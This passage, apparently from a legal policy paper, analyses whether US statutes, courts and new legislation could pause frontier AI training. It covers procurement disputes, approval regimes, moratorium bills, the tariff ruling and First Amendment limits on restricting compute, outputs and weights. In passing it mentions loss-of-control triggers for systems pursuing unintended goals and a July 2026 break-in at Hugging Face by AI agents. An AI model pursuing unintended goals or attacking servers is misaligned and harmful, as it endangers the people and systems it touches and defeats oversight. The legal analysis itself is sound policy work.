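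The evidence on motive is more mixed. Hegseth's January memorandum covered every AI supplier, so he probably did not make the original demand because of Anthropic's opinions. The case for retaliation rests on the size of the penalty for refusing and the insults that came with it. Lin's view seems the more persuasive for the February 27 directives, in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs." It is less certain for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed, because a customer may well stop buying from a supplier that rejects its standard terms.

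The dispute also gives critics only limited evidence about emergency power. The government was acting partly as a customer, and nothing it did stopped Anthropic from training models or selling them to the public. The dispute does not show why the government issued the June export-control order, which came from a different department.

Supporters of an emergency statute can cite the same facts. If officials can already do this much under procurement law, refusing to write a new statute will not protect companies, but a carefully worded one might. Hegseth applied two laws to one company on the same day, for largely the same reasons. One law's narrow definition gave Lin grounds to set his decision aside, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her reading. He won under the other law, which has a broad definition. This suggests that much depends on how narrowly Congress defines the trigger.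 The loss-of-control trigger in H.R. 9917 is closer to the broad kind, since it covers any system pursuing an unintended goal.

Critics can answer that even a good definition helps only if a court applies it in time. Lin acted 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took a month to rule on the other designation, then declined to suspend it. According to Clearinghouse, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. The exclusion has lasted nine months. If a developer challenged a shutdown order during a declared emergency, many judges would probably weigh its losses the same way. Time limits and faster review could reduce that problem, but Congress would have to write them into the law.

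### Approval before training and release

The alternative closest to an emergency power is approval regulation, a form of licensing. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how such a system could survive in court. They would require developers to get approval before training a model, before publishing its weights, and before offering access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Each time, the developer would have to show through tests and analysis that going ahead was safe.

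Some proposals for regulating AI borrow from three federal agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, then separately approves its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory research through clinical trials and after it goes on sale, so regulators are more likely to find dangers before approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a separate license to run it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, such features might isolate a system from outside networks and prevent anyone from copying its weights out.

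Under approval regulation, the developer in the Ohio case would have applied for a permit before the run began. The regulator would already know how many chips the developer planned to use, when it would start and which safety tests it would run. An official in an emergency might spend days collecting these facts. Approval regulation also addresses part of the abuse problem, because every developer above the threshold has to apply. An official who wanted to punish one developer would have to refuse it a permit that its competitors had received on similar evidence, and a court could compare the files.

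Mark and Scher also note that the government created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, and they argue that a similar delay could be fatal with a system more intelligent than people. They present approval regulation as a legally sound example but do not specifically endorse prioritizing it. They accept that emergency law may have a place in "a true emergency." They also think Congress would have to pass new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize powers of vast economic or political significance. Their main doubt is that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

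Supporters of emergency power argue that standing rules may come too late. The weaker version of this argument is that Congress may not create an approval system in time. That is quite possible, but it counts equally against a new emergency statute, which needs the same votes. It supports only those who would rely on the DPA, IEEPA and other laws already in force.

The stronger version concerns surprises. The Ohio developer could have had a valid permit, an honest safety plan and a clean record, and still have received alarming test results on the twelfth day. Someone would then need the power to stop the run at once. Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators can all suspend an approval quickly when they find an imminent danger, and an AI regulator would presumably want the same power. A working approval system would therefore probably include its own emergency power, but a narrower one, held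 by an agency that already knew the developer. That may be the best argument for building the approval system first.

### Bans and pauses by act of Congress

A legislated halt would leave the decision to Congress. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill for an immediate national moratorium on AI data centers. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, shared its gains with workers, and did not raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without their own safeguards.

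Ocasio-Cortez described the bill's purpose as stopping "the expansion of these data centers," so it would presumably leave the finished Ohio site running. The moratorium could also last indefinitely, as emergencies can, because ending it depends on whether workers have received a fair share of the gains from AI, and reasonable people could argue about that for years.

Sanders's later bill targets the models themselves. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and set up model reviews. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*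 that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the pause ended, and that employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

The difficult part is the definition of superintelligence, which may already cover products on the market. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, the day Sanders announced the plan, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a court found that Astra met the definition, the permanent ban would apply to it from the start.

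A general pause has an advantage over an emergency order because it would bind every developer and no President could choose the target. It would stop the Ohio run on the day it took effect, but it would also stop harmless runs. Discretion would return later, when the new agency supervised the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a model is more drastic than the shutdown in H.R. 9917, which requires the company to preserve the weights.

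The objection that such laws will come too late is strongest here. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. At the end of September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January, but a ban would still have to pass the Senate and be signed by a President who has resisted calls for more oversight.

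### Voluntary reviews and pledges

President Trump chose a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, his early-June order on model reviews, includes a clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing. This approach is attractive in practice because it needs no vote in Congress, can change as quickly as the technology, and relies on the people who understand the models best.

The clause did little to protect developers, since the June export-control order soon made Anthropic apply for a license after all. The government's later request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 was only nominally voluntary, because officials had just forced a competitor's models offline. Such a request also comes without the written findings or the appeal that a statute could require. Critics of emergency power and supporters of a new statute both have reason to dislike such requests.

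In statements collected by Sanders's office, the heads of the laboratories have expressed interest in slowing down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries also did. By September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all calling for more government oversight, and technology executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

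Hassabis and Amodei made their offers conditional on others stopping too, including developers in other countries. If every laboratory waits for proof that the others have stopped, they may all continue, even if each would prefer a slower pace. Supporters of emergency power see this as a reason for government orders, since an order binding all American developers at once would remove the fear of falling behind a domestic competitor. Such an order would not meet the condition about other countries, which only an international agreement could do.

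The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, followed on September 29, six days after the superintelligence bill came out. It may make cooperation easier when the companies and the government agree about a danger. A company that broke a public promise might face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission, but such a case would take far longer than a training run. Honest disagreement is harder to handle, because the accord would not oblige a developer to stop. On the twelfth day in Ohio, the developer might study the same test results as the government and decide that its safeguards were good enough, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

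## Whether general emergency statutes reach domestic AI training

If the Ohio developer refuses to stop, the President's lawyers have to choose a statute, and a judge may have to decide whether the DPA (1950) or IEEPA (1977) covers the training of an AI model. Congress wrote neither with AI in mind. A tariff case is the best recent guide to how a court would read them.

### The tariff ruling

In early 2025 President Trump declared two national emergencies, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and one over the trade deficit. Citing IEEPA, he imposed duties of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10 percent on most Chinese goods, and later at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases, arguing that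 IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation did not include a power to tax it.

The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs by 6–3 on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, because it found no tariff power in IEEPA. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the text. IEEPA lists nine things the President may do to a transaction, from investigating it to prohibiting it, and the list does not mention tariffs or duties. Many other statutes let an agency regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. No earlier President had found a tariff power in IEEPA in almost fifty years.

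The Court declined to say what else the President may do to imports under IEEPA. The majority also did not rule on the challengers' argument that trade deficits were not an "unusual and extraordinary threat," so the case does not help a developer who thinks the President has exaggerated the danger of its model.

### How the Justices divided over major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read a vague or general phrase as granting a power of vast economic or political significance, even if the phrase could have that meaning. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that permission to "waive or modify" student-loan rules did not let the Secretary of Education cancel $430 billion of debt.

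Roberts would have applied the doctrine to the tariffs as well. The government sought an exception for emergency statutes, arguing that Congress words them broadly on purpose. Roberts rejected it, citing Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies," and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force. He also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of the opinion, so it does not bind later courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains.

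Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough to show that it does not authorize tariffs. She counted 99 permitted actions by combining the statute's nine verbs with the eleven kinds of dealing they apply to, such as "use" and "transfer." She reasoned that if "regulate importation" covered tariffs, it would be the only one of the 99 that raised money. Jackson added that the committee reports behind IEEPA describe a power to control or freeze property transactions with a foreign interest.

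Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He considered tariffs a traditional way to regulate imports and noted that President Nixon had defended a 10 percent tariff in court under the same statutory words. He found it strange that the President could block all imports from China but could not impose even a one-dollar tariff on one of them. He argued that Congress had studied emergency powers closely in the 1970s and cut many of them back, but still chose to leave the President flexible tools for unforeseeable crises. He also argued that Congress usually gives the President broad discretion in foreign affairs deliberately, so courts should read such statutes as written, without applying the major questions doctrine.

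| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Major questions doctrine in a domestic case | Major questions doctrine in a foreign affairs case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Apply it | Apply it, at least to tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Do not apply it | Do not apply it |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Apply it | Do not apply it |

At most three Justices would apply the doctrine in a foreign affairs case, as Kavanaugh noted, but six would in a domestic one. The outcome could depend heavily on whether the Court sees a pause on AI training in Ohio as foreign policy or as the regulation of an American company.

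The six also differ in how strictly they would apply the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch wants a clear statement from Congress and compares the executive branch to an agent acting for an employer. He cites, among other examples, an 1841 English case in which a mine manager borrowed money on the owners' credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court held that he needed express authority even then. Barrett sees the doctrine as ordinary interpretation in context, and would accept less obvious signs that Congress meant to grant a power. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that her support is now "nominal at best" and that the doctrine may matter less in future. He points out that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests the result would have been different without the doctrine. He may be right, but that helps the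 government only a little, since the tariffs failed on an ordinary reading too.

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats the refusal of an emergency exception as a "holding" that challengers can apply to other emergency statutes, and suggests similar arguments against sanctions and export controls. But only three Justices supported that refusal, too few to make it a holding. *Nebraska* is the better authority on emergencies because a majority there rejected nearly the same argument about a different emergency law. On sanctions and export controls, the count of Justices favors the government.

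### What the ruling means for an order to stop computing

An order to stop a training run fits IEEPA's text better than a tariff did. The 99 actions Kagan counted in the statute include prohibiting the use of property, and Roberts contrasted tariffs with blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, which Presidents have long done under the statute. A thirty-day pause is a milder form of prohibition, whereas the majority thought a tax was different in kind. But if the government tried to slow training by charging developers for every chip-hour above a threshold, the charge would raise revenue and would probably fail for the same reason as the tariffs.

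The foreign-interest requirement, however, now looks like a bigger obstacle. Roberts described IEEPA's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce," and six Justices joined that description. The Ohio developer sells to foreigners, but training a model on its own chips is not foreign commerce in any ordinary sense. Its lawyers would argue that the London bank's lien is a pretext for controlling domestic production.

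The government's answer is that the statute covers "any interest," and that Roberts was explaining why a tax did not belong in the list, not adding a new limit. On the text alone, this is probably the better argument. But many large American companies have a foreign lender, landlord or co-owner, so if a lien is enough, the same argument would let a President who declared the right emergency idle a car plant or a refinery. A judge who noticed this would want clearer authorization from Congress.

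The cost of the order matters less than the breadth of the power claimed. Thirty days of the Ohio cluster's time is worth about $104 million, while the smallest sum Roberts cited from a past major questions case, apart from an unspecified "billions of dollars," was nearly $50 billion. But Roberts was concerned with the whole power the President claimed, which he described as unlimited in amount, duration and scope. The developer would describe a power to halt any business with a foreign creditor in the same way. An order that named one run, set out the test results and expired after thirty days would be easier to defend, though the legal theory behind it would be just as broad.

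Kavanaugh's dissent sets out four things the Court looks at when it decides whether Congress has spoken clearly enough, and Gorsuch mostly accepts the list. For the Ohio order they point in different directions:

- Whether the government is using an old statute for a new purpose. It would be, since Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to deal with foreign property and foreign threats.
- How earlier Presidents have read the statute. They have used it often, and a court did let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets, but there is no obvious precedent for stopping an American company's production because the product is dangerous.
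- Whether the subject is within the official's expertise. Terrorism and biological weapons clearly are. Judging an unfinished model's safety tests is less familiar work for the White House.
- Whether the wording is obscure. "Prohibit" and "use" are plain words in the main provision of an important statute, which helps the government.

Failed bills can also count against the government, because the Court has been more skeptical when it claims a power that Congress has "conspicuously and repeatedly declined to enact." The AI Kill Switch Act has been in committee for only a few months, which does not amount to repeated refusal. But if several Congresses consider bills to halt AI training and pass none of them, a President who relies on the old statutes will be in a weaker position than one who acted before the bills existed.

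The DPA raises different problems, but its wording helps the government in one way that IEEPA's does not. The government had relied on a 1976 case that let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law about adjusting imports. Roberts distinguished that case partly because the law let the President take such action "as he deems necessary," and he noted that IEEPA has no such sweeping language. The DPA's allocation clause has similar language, but the developer would reply that the clause gives the President discretion over how to allocate, and that merely banning training is not allocation.

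The government might also argue that the DPA falls within Kavanaugh's exception, since he included national security along with foreign policy. But he relied on a distinction between external and internal affairs from Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*. Jackson voted in that case against a President who had seized domestic steel mills in wartime, so his opinion is an awkward source for a power over a domestic data center.

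### Emergency rules and the end of deference

*National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (*NFIB v. OSHA*, 2022) shows how the Supreme Court treats an emergency order that goes beyond a statute's usual subject. In 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used its power to issue temporary emergency standards without the usual public comment. It required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that each worker was vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The rule covered about 84 million people, and OSHA had issued nothing like it in its half century of existence. The Court blocked the rule, holding that Congress had told OSHA to set workplace safety standards, "not broad public health measures."

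The three dissenters thought the statute's broad language, its emergency provision and the size of the crisis were enough. Gorsuch raised their position in the tariff case, where two of them, Kagan and Sotomayor, read similarly broad language much more narrowly. Levin calls Gorsuch's criticism odd, because judges routinely read one broad statute more expansively than another when the contexts differ. The Ohio developer therefore could not count on the votes of the three Justices who reject the major questions doctrine, because they might find that the DPA's context supports a broad reading.

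In *Biden v. Missouri*, decided the same day as *NFIB*, the Court allowed a vaccine requirement for millions of health care workers. The statute did not mention vaccines either, but it let the government set safety conditions for health care facilities, and states commonly required their health workers to be vaccinated.

The two vaccine cases can guide drafting. The draft DPA order that gave the Ohio chips defense work would resemble the health care rule, since the statute is meant to direct industrial capacity to defense needs. An order that simply banned the run because the model might endanger the public would be closer to the OSHA rule. Calling the danger an emergency would not fix the mismatch between the order and the statute, just as it did not for OSHA.

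Courts also give less weight now to the government's interpretation of a statute. Under *Chevron* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's consistent view persuasive and still respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted.

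For compute, *Loper Bright* matters most where the Commerce Department has already adopted an interpretation that favors the government. One of its DPA regulations treats an order to stop or reduce production as a kind of allocation. Before 2024, the government could have asked a court to defer to that interpretation. Now it has to persuade the judge that the interpretation is correct, though it helps that the department wrote the regulation before any dispute over AI training arose. Export controls may be a partial exception. *Loper Bright* rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the export-control statute exempts the department from most of that act, so the government could argue that its interpretation of "export" still deserves some weight.

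### What Congress could authorize

A new statute would avoid most of these disputes if Congress has the power to regulate AI training and does not delegate too much of that power to the executive branch.

Congress's power to regulate domestic AI training is the easier question. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long read this to include local activity that substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it held that Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market. The case for federal power over a frontier training run is much stronger, because the developer buys chips from other states and countries, may draw power from a regional grid, and plans to sell the model nationwide. The reasoning in *Raich* would probably cover even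 a university that trained a large model without selling it.

The main limit on the commerce power comes from the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act, in which a majority of Justices concluded that Congress could not use this power to make people buy health insurance. On this view, Congress may regulate existing commerce but may not force people into it. A pause does not force anyone into a market, because it only stops something a company is already doing. Nor does a duty to maintain an off switch, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, because it applies to companies already selling access to their models.

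The commerce power belongs to Congress. Its breadth does not help a President who relies on an old statute, because it does not show that Congress used the power in 1950 or 1977 to cover AI training.

Limits on delegation are less settled. Congress may let officials fill in the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a delegation to the executive branch for lack of such a principle since 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, one of that year's cases, the law let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but did not specify when he should do so. A statute that let an official cap computing at will would have a similar defect.

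In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept its lenient test for delegations of power by Congress. It upheld a program in which the Federal Communications Commission charges telecommunications companies to help pay for phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. But Justice Kagan's majority opinion noted that officials need more guidance from Congress when their action affects the whole national economy. A power to issue an order to one developer after a defined incident should pass easily, but a power to limit every developer's computing would need more guidance, such as a compute threshold, a list of dangers that justify a cap and a maximum duration.

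Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, who dissented in *Consumers' Research*, would probably demand more than the current test does. Thomas wrote in his tariff dissent that Congress may freely delegate power over foreign trade, which he regards as a privilege. But he wrote that Congress may not delegate, even in clear terms, the power to make rules for interstate commerce that are enforced by fines or prison. On his view, Congress could let the President decide which chips may be exported, but Congress itself would have to write the rules for chips inside the country.

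Gorsuch also gave a practical reason for reading delegations narrowly. If a court finds a power in an unclear statute, Congress can take it back only by passing a new law, and a President who wants to keep the power will veto that law. Kavanaugh replied that Congress can refuse to fund the policy. That is a fair answer for tariffs, which need customs officers to collect them, but a weaker one for an order to stop computing, which costs the government almost nothing to keep in force.

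### Three orders, from least to most risky

The safest of three possible orders under current law would be a presidential order under IEEPA barring U.S. cloud companies from renting large clusters to foreign customers. The foreign interest is beyond dispute, and a cloud company with foreign customers fits Roberts's phrase about domestic actors in foreign commerce. At most three Justices would consider the major questions doctrine, and Kavanaugh noted that neither the challengers nor the majority disputed the President's power to impose a complete embargo on a country's goods. A challenge to the order's scope would be the most likely to succeed. If the evidence concerned Chinese laboratories, a judge might ask why the ban also covered a hospital in Toronto. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might also protect some uses.

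A thirty-day pause on the Ohio run is considerably riskier. The President could cite both statutes in one order, and the government would need to win on only one. IEEPA's wording covers a pause, but the foreign interest it requires is doubtful here. The DPA requires no foreign interest, but its wording supports a pause less well. If the order simply banned the run, the government's chance of winning would probably be slightly below even. It might be slightly above even if the order assigned the chips to real defense work and the test results were alarming. Judges do not want to be responsible for a biological attack, and that could matter as much as the statutory wording.

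A nationwide cap, such as a ban on all training runs above 10^26 operations, would very likely fail. IEEPA could not support it because developers whose chips had no foreign owner or lender would be exempt. The DPA would require the findings on scarcity and defense needs described earlier, which do not match the purpose of a cap. Even Justices who reject the major questions doctrine could strike the cap down if the President skipped those findings. For the other six, it would resemble *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not give the EPA power to move the whole country away from coal. The amounts of money at stake would also be comparable, since the New Carlisle site alone cost $35 billion. Mark and Scher's view that an approval system would need new legislation applies at least as strongly to a cap.

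A clear statute would help the cap most, the Ohio pause nearly as much, and the cloud ban only a little. The cap's main defect is that no statute clearly authorizes it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not authorize any of the three, because it does not cover training or the rental of clusters.

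## Whether limiting compute limits speech

A clear statute would authorize an emergency order, but the order would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech." A developer could argue that its code, its models and their answers are all speech. The strength of that argument depends mostly on what the order stops.

A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, and few do. The government has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Some conduct falls outside the First Amendment, even if it communicates something.

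### Idling chips

An order to switch off chips regardless of what they are computing carries the least First Amendment risk. Mark and Scher place hardware outside the amendment's scope. The closest precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials sought to close an adult bookstore because customers used it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply because the law was aimed at conduct with no expressive element, even though the closure would stop the sale of books.

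The developer's best reply is *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only the largest papers paid, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total. A compute threshold also singles out a few large companies by how much they consume. However, the Court left room for treating a company differently if some "special characteristic" of the company justifies it. Danger might be such a characteristic, because a model trained with 10^26 operations may well be more dangerous than one trained with a thousandth of that, whereas a newspaper's size doesn't make it more dangerous. The government would need evidence that the larger models are more dangerous, and evidence for setting the threshold roughly where it did.

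### Stopping a training run

A pause on the Ohio run would probably face the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. Under that test, a law aimed at conduct may incidentally burden speech if the government has the power to pass it, it furthers an important interest, that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the burden is no greater than the interest requires. A thirty-day pause on one run, based on alarming test results, would easily meet most of these conditions.

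Paradis (2024) argues for strict scrutiny rather than the *O'Brien* test in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He reasons that engineers make editorial judgments when they choose and weight the text that a model learns from. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's curation of other people's posts as expression. On his view, strict scrutiny applies to any law directed at the size or development of a language model, which would include most compute thresholds.

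But the companies in *NetChoice* were presenting their selections to the public. The Ohio developer, on the twelfth day of its run, has presented nothing to anyone, and an order that applies regardless of what is in the training data does not override the developer's choices about that data. Paradis's argument would be much stronger against an order to remove biology papers from the data.

The hardest condition in *O'Brien* to meet is that the government's interest be unrelated to expression. The government wants to stop the Ohio run because the finished model might explain to terrorists how to make a biological weapon, and an explanation is speech. If the fear were that the model would break into computer networks by itself, the government could describe the danger as conduct. *TikTok v. Garland* is the best recent guide to how much the reason for an order matters.

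### What the TikTok case adds

In 2024 Congress passed a law effectively banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The Court was unsure whether the First Amendment applied to a rule about who controls a company, but assumed it did because a ban would clearly burden 170 million American users. It then applied intermediate scrutiny.

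The Court upheld the law because the government wanted to keep China from collecting users' personal data, an aim unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. The government had also cited the risk that China would secretly manipulate the videos people saw, a reason based on content. The Court did not decide how to treat a law with both kinds of reason, because it found that Congress would have passed this one to protect the data alone. In the court below, Ginsburg and Srinivasan (2024) had both voted to uphold the law, Ginsburg after assuming that strict scrutiny applied and Srinivasan under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

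Much of this helps the government in the Ohio case. The Court deferred substantially to official judgments about national security, and it accepted a prediction about what China might do without proof that China had done it. Intermediate scrutiny also does not require the government to choose the least restrictive option. But the Court was deferring to Congress, which had acted after years of negotiation with ByteDance and had given TikTok 270 days to comply. A Cabinet secretary who signed an order overnight would have much less evidence on the record. The Court also called its holding narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

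The Court considered the TikTok law content-neutral partly because TikTok could not escape it by changing what it said, and that reasoning could hurt the government. Anthropic did something close to that in June 2026, when it trained a classifier to block certain requests and the Commerce Department lifted its controls. A court could see this as a sign that the June order was about content. The government would answer that the requests were for finding and exploiting software flaws, so the order targeted what the output could do. The Ohio developer could also argue that a pause was about content if it ended once the developer's model refused questions about pathogens. The government's answer would be weaker in that case because the output is an explanation for a person to read.

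### Withholding a model's answers

The risk rises again when an order stops people from using a finished model. The developer might claim the model's answers as its own speech, or users might claim them as theirs because they wrote the prompts. The safest claim is probably the user's right to receive information, which does not require the speaker to be human or even to have rights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people produce with a language model as an amplified form of human speech, but not to treat the model as a speaker.

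Courts have not settled whether AI output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit over her son's suicide, allowed the chatbot company Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive its chatbots' output. But she declined to hold that the output was protected speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses that the judge added the words "at this stage." The parties later settled, so she never returned to the question. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes her reasoning as contrary to "law and logic." Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* explains that some scholars think a language model's output is not speech because the model has no intention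 to communicate.

More rulings are likely soon, since Tone (2026), *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in one of them, a widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense. Tone works for a free-speech group and thinks the amendment should protect most chatbot advice, but he accepts that harm done by AI agents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, may not involve speech at all. An order to stop agents that are attacking someone's servers therefore has a much better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than an order to stop a chatbot.

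Suppose an ordinary, publicly released chatbot gives useful answers about making pathogens. An order to block only those answers would restrict the least speech, but because it targets a subject, it would be content-based and trigger strict scrutiny. An order to shut down the whole model appears content-neutral, but it may restrict substantially more speech than necessary, since it would also stop people from getting help with tax forms and French homework. The AI Kill Switch Act raises this problem because it calls for the Department of Homeland Security to consider milder steps, such as disabling one capability.

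The narrow order would still have a fair chance under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from training two foreign terrorist organizations in peaceful uses of international law, without proof that either was planning an attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the spread of biological weapons through AI is a close analogy. The analogy is somewhat weaker than they suggest, because the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to work directly with known terrorists, while a chatbot company sells to the public. But instructions for a pathogen are far more dangerous than lessons in conflict resolution, and blocking them leaves the rest of the model available.

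### Model weights and the cases on code

Whether the government may forbid a developer to publish its weights depends on a line of cases about software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Export rules required a license to publish either, and the State Department refused to grant him one. A federal trial court ruled for him, holding that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

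*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024), the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work before those judges could rule.

Two other appeals courts did leave binding opinions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that only musicians can read. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It accepted that code, including the object code that machines run, can be speech when one programmer shares it with another.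 It still upheld a ban on posting the program because the law was aimed at what the code did.

Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python and discuss them. Nobody writes the weights or reads them one by one, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code. They also say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but this overstates the withdrawn opinion, in which the panel expressly took no view on the question. Rozenshtein reaches the same conclusion about weights, but makes exceptions for someone who publishes them mainly as a protest and for restrictions that keep people from using a model at all.

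Paradis reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that algorithms are instructions, which courts usually let the government regulate under *O'Brien*, while a language model's weights are data that represent a huge body of human speech. He answers the objection that people can't read weights by noting that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. But a CD player recovers the same song every time, and someone chose that song, whereas a model's weights can produce countless contradictory answers that no one chose in advance.

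A February 2026 ruling supports Mark and Scher's position on weights but makes their general rule about algorithms less secure. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* concerned a state law against distributing computer files for 3D-printed guns. Writing for the Third Circuit, Judge Krause (2026) held that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment, and that a challenger must show how a particular use of code communicates ideas. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. The relevant facts include what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint left out too many of these facts.

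Under that approach, the same file could get different treatment depending on who shares it and why. A developer that posts weights so that customers can run the model is distributing a tool, while a laboratory that shares them with researchers who will study how the model represents ideas has a better claim to First Amendment protection. That claim should get stronger as interpretability research lets people read more of what is in the weights.

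The law here may change soon. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take its case, arguing that the Third Circuit has split from other appeals courts on when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

### Forbidding publication

If model weights are speech, an order against releasing them is a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it occurs. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. An order against publishing research carries the most legal risk, because everyone agrees that a scientific paper is speech.

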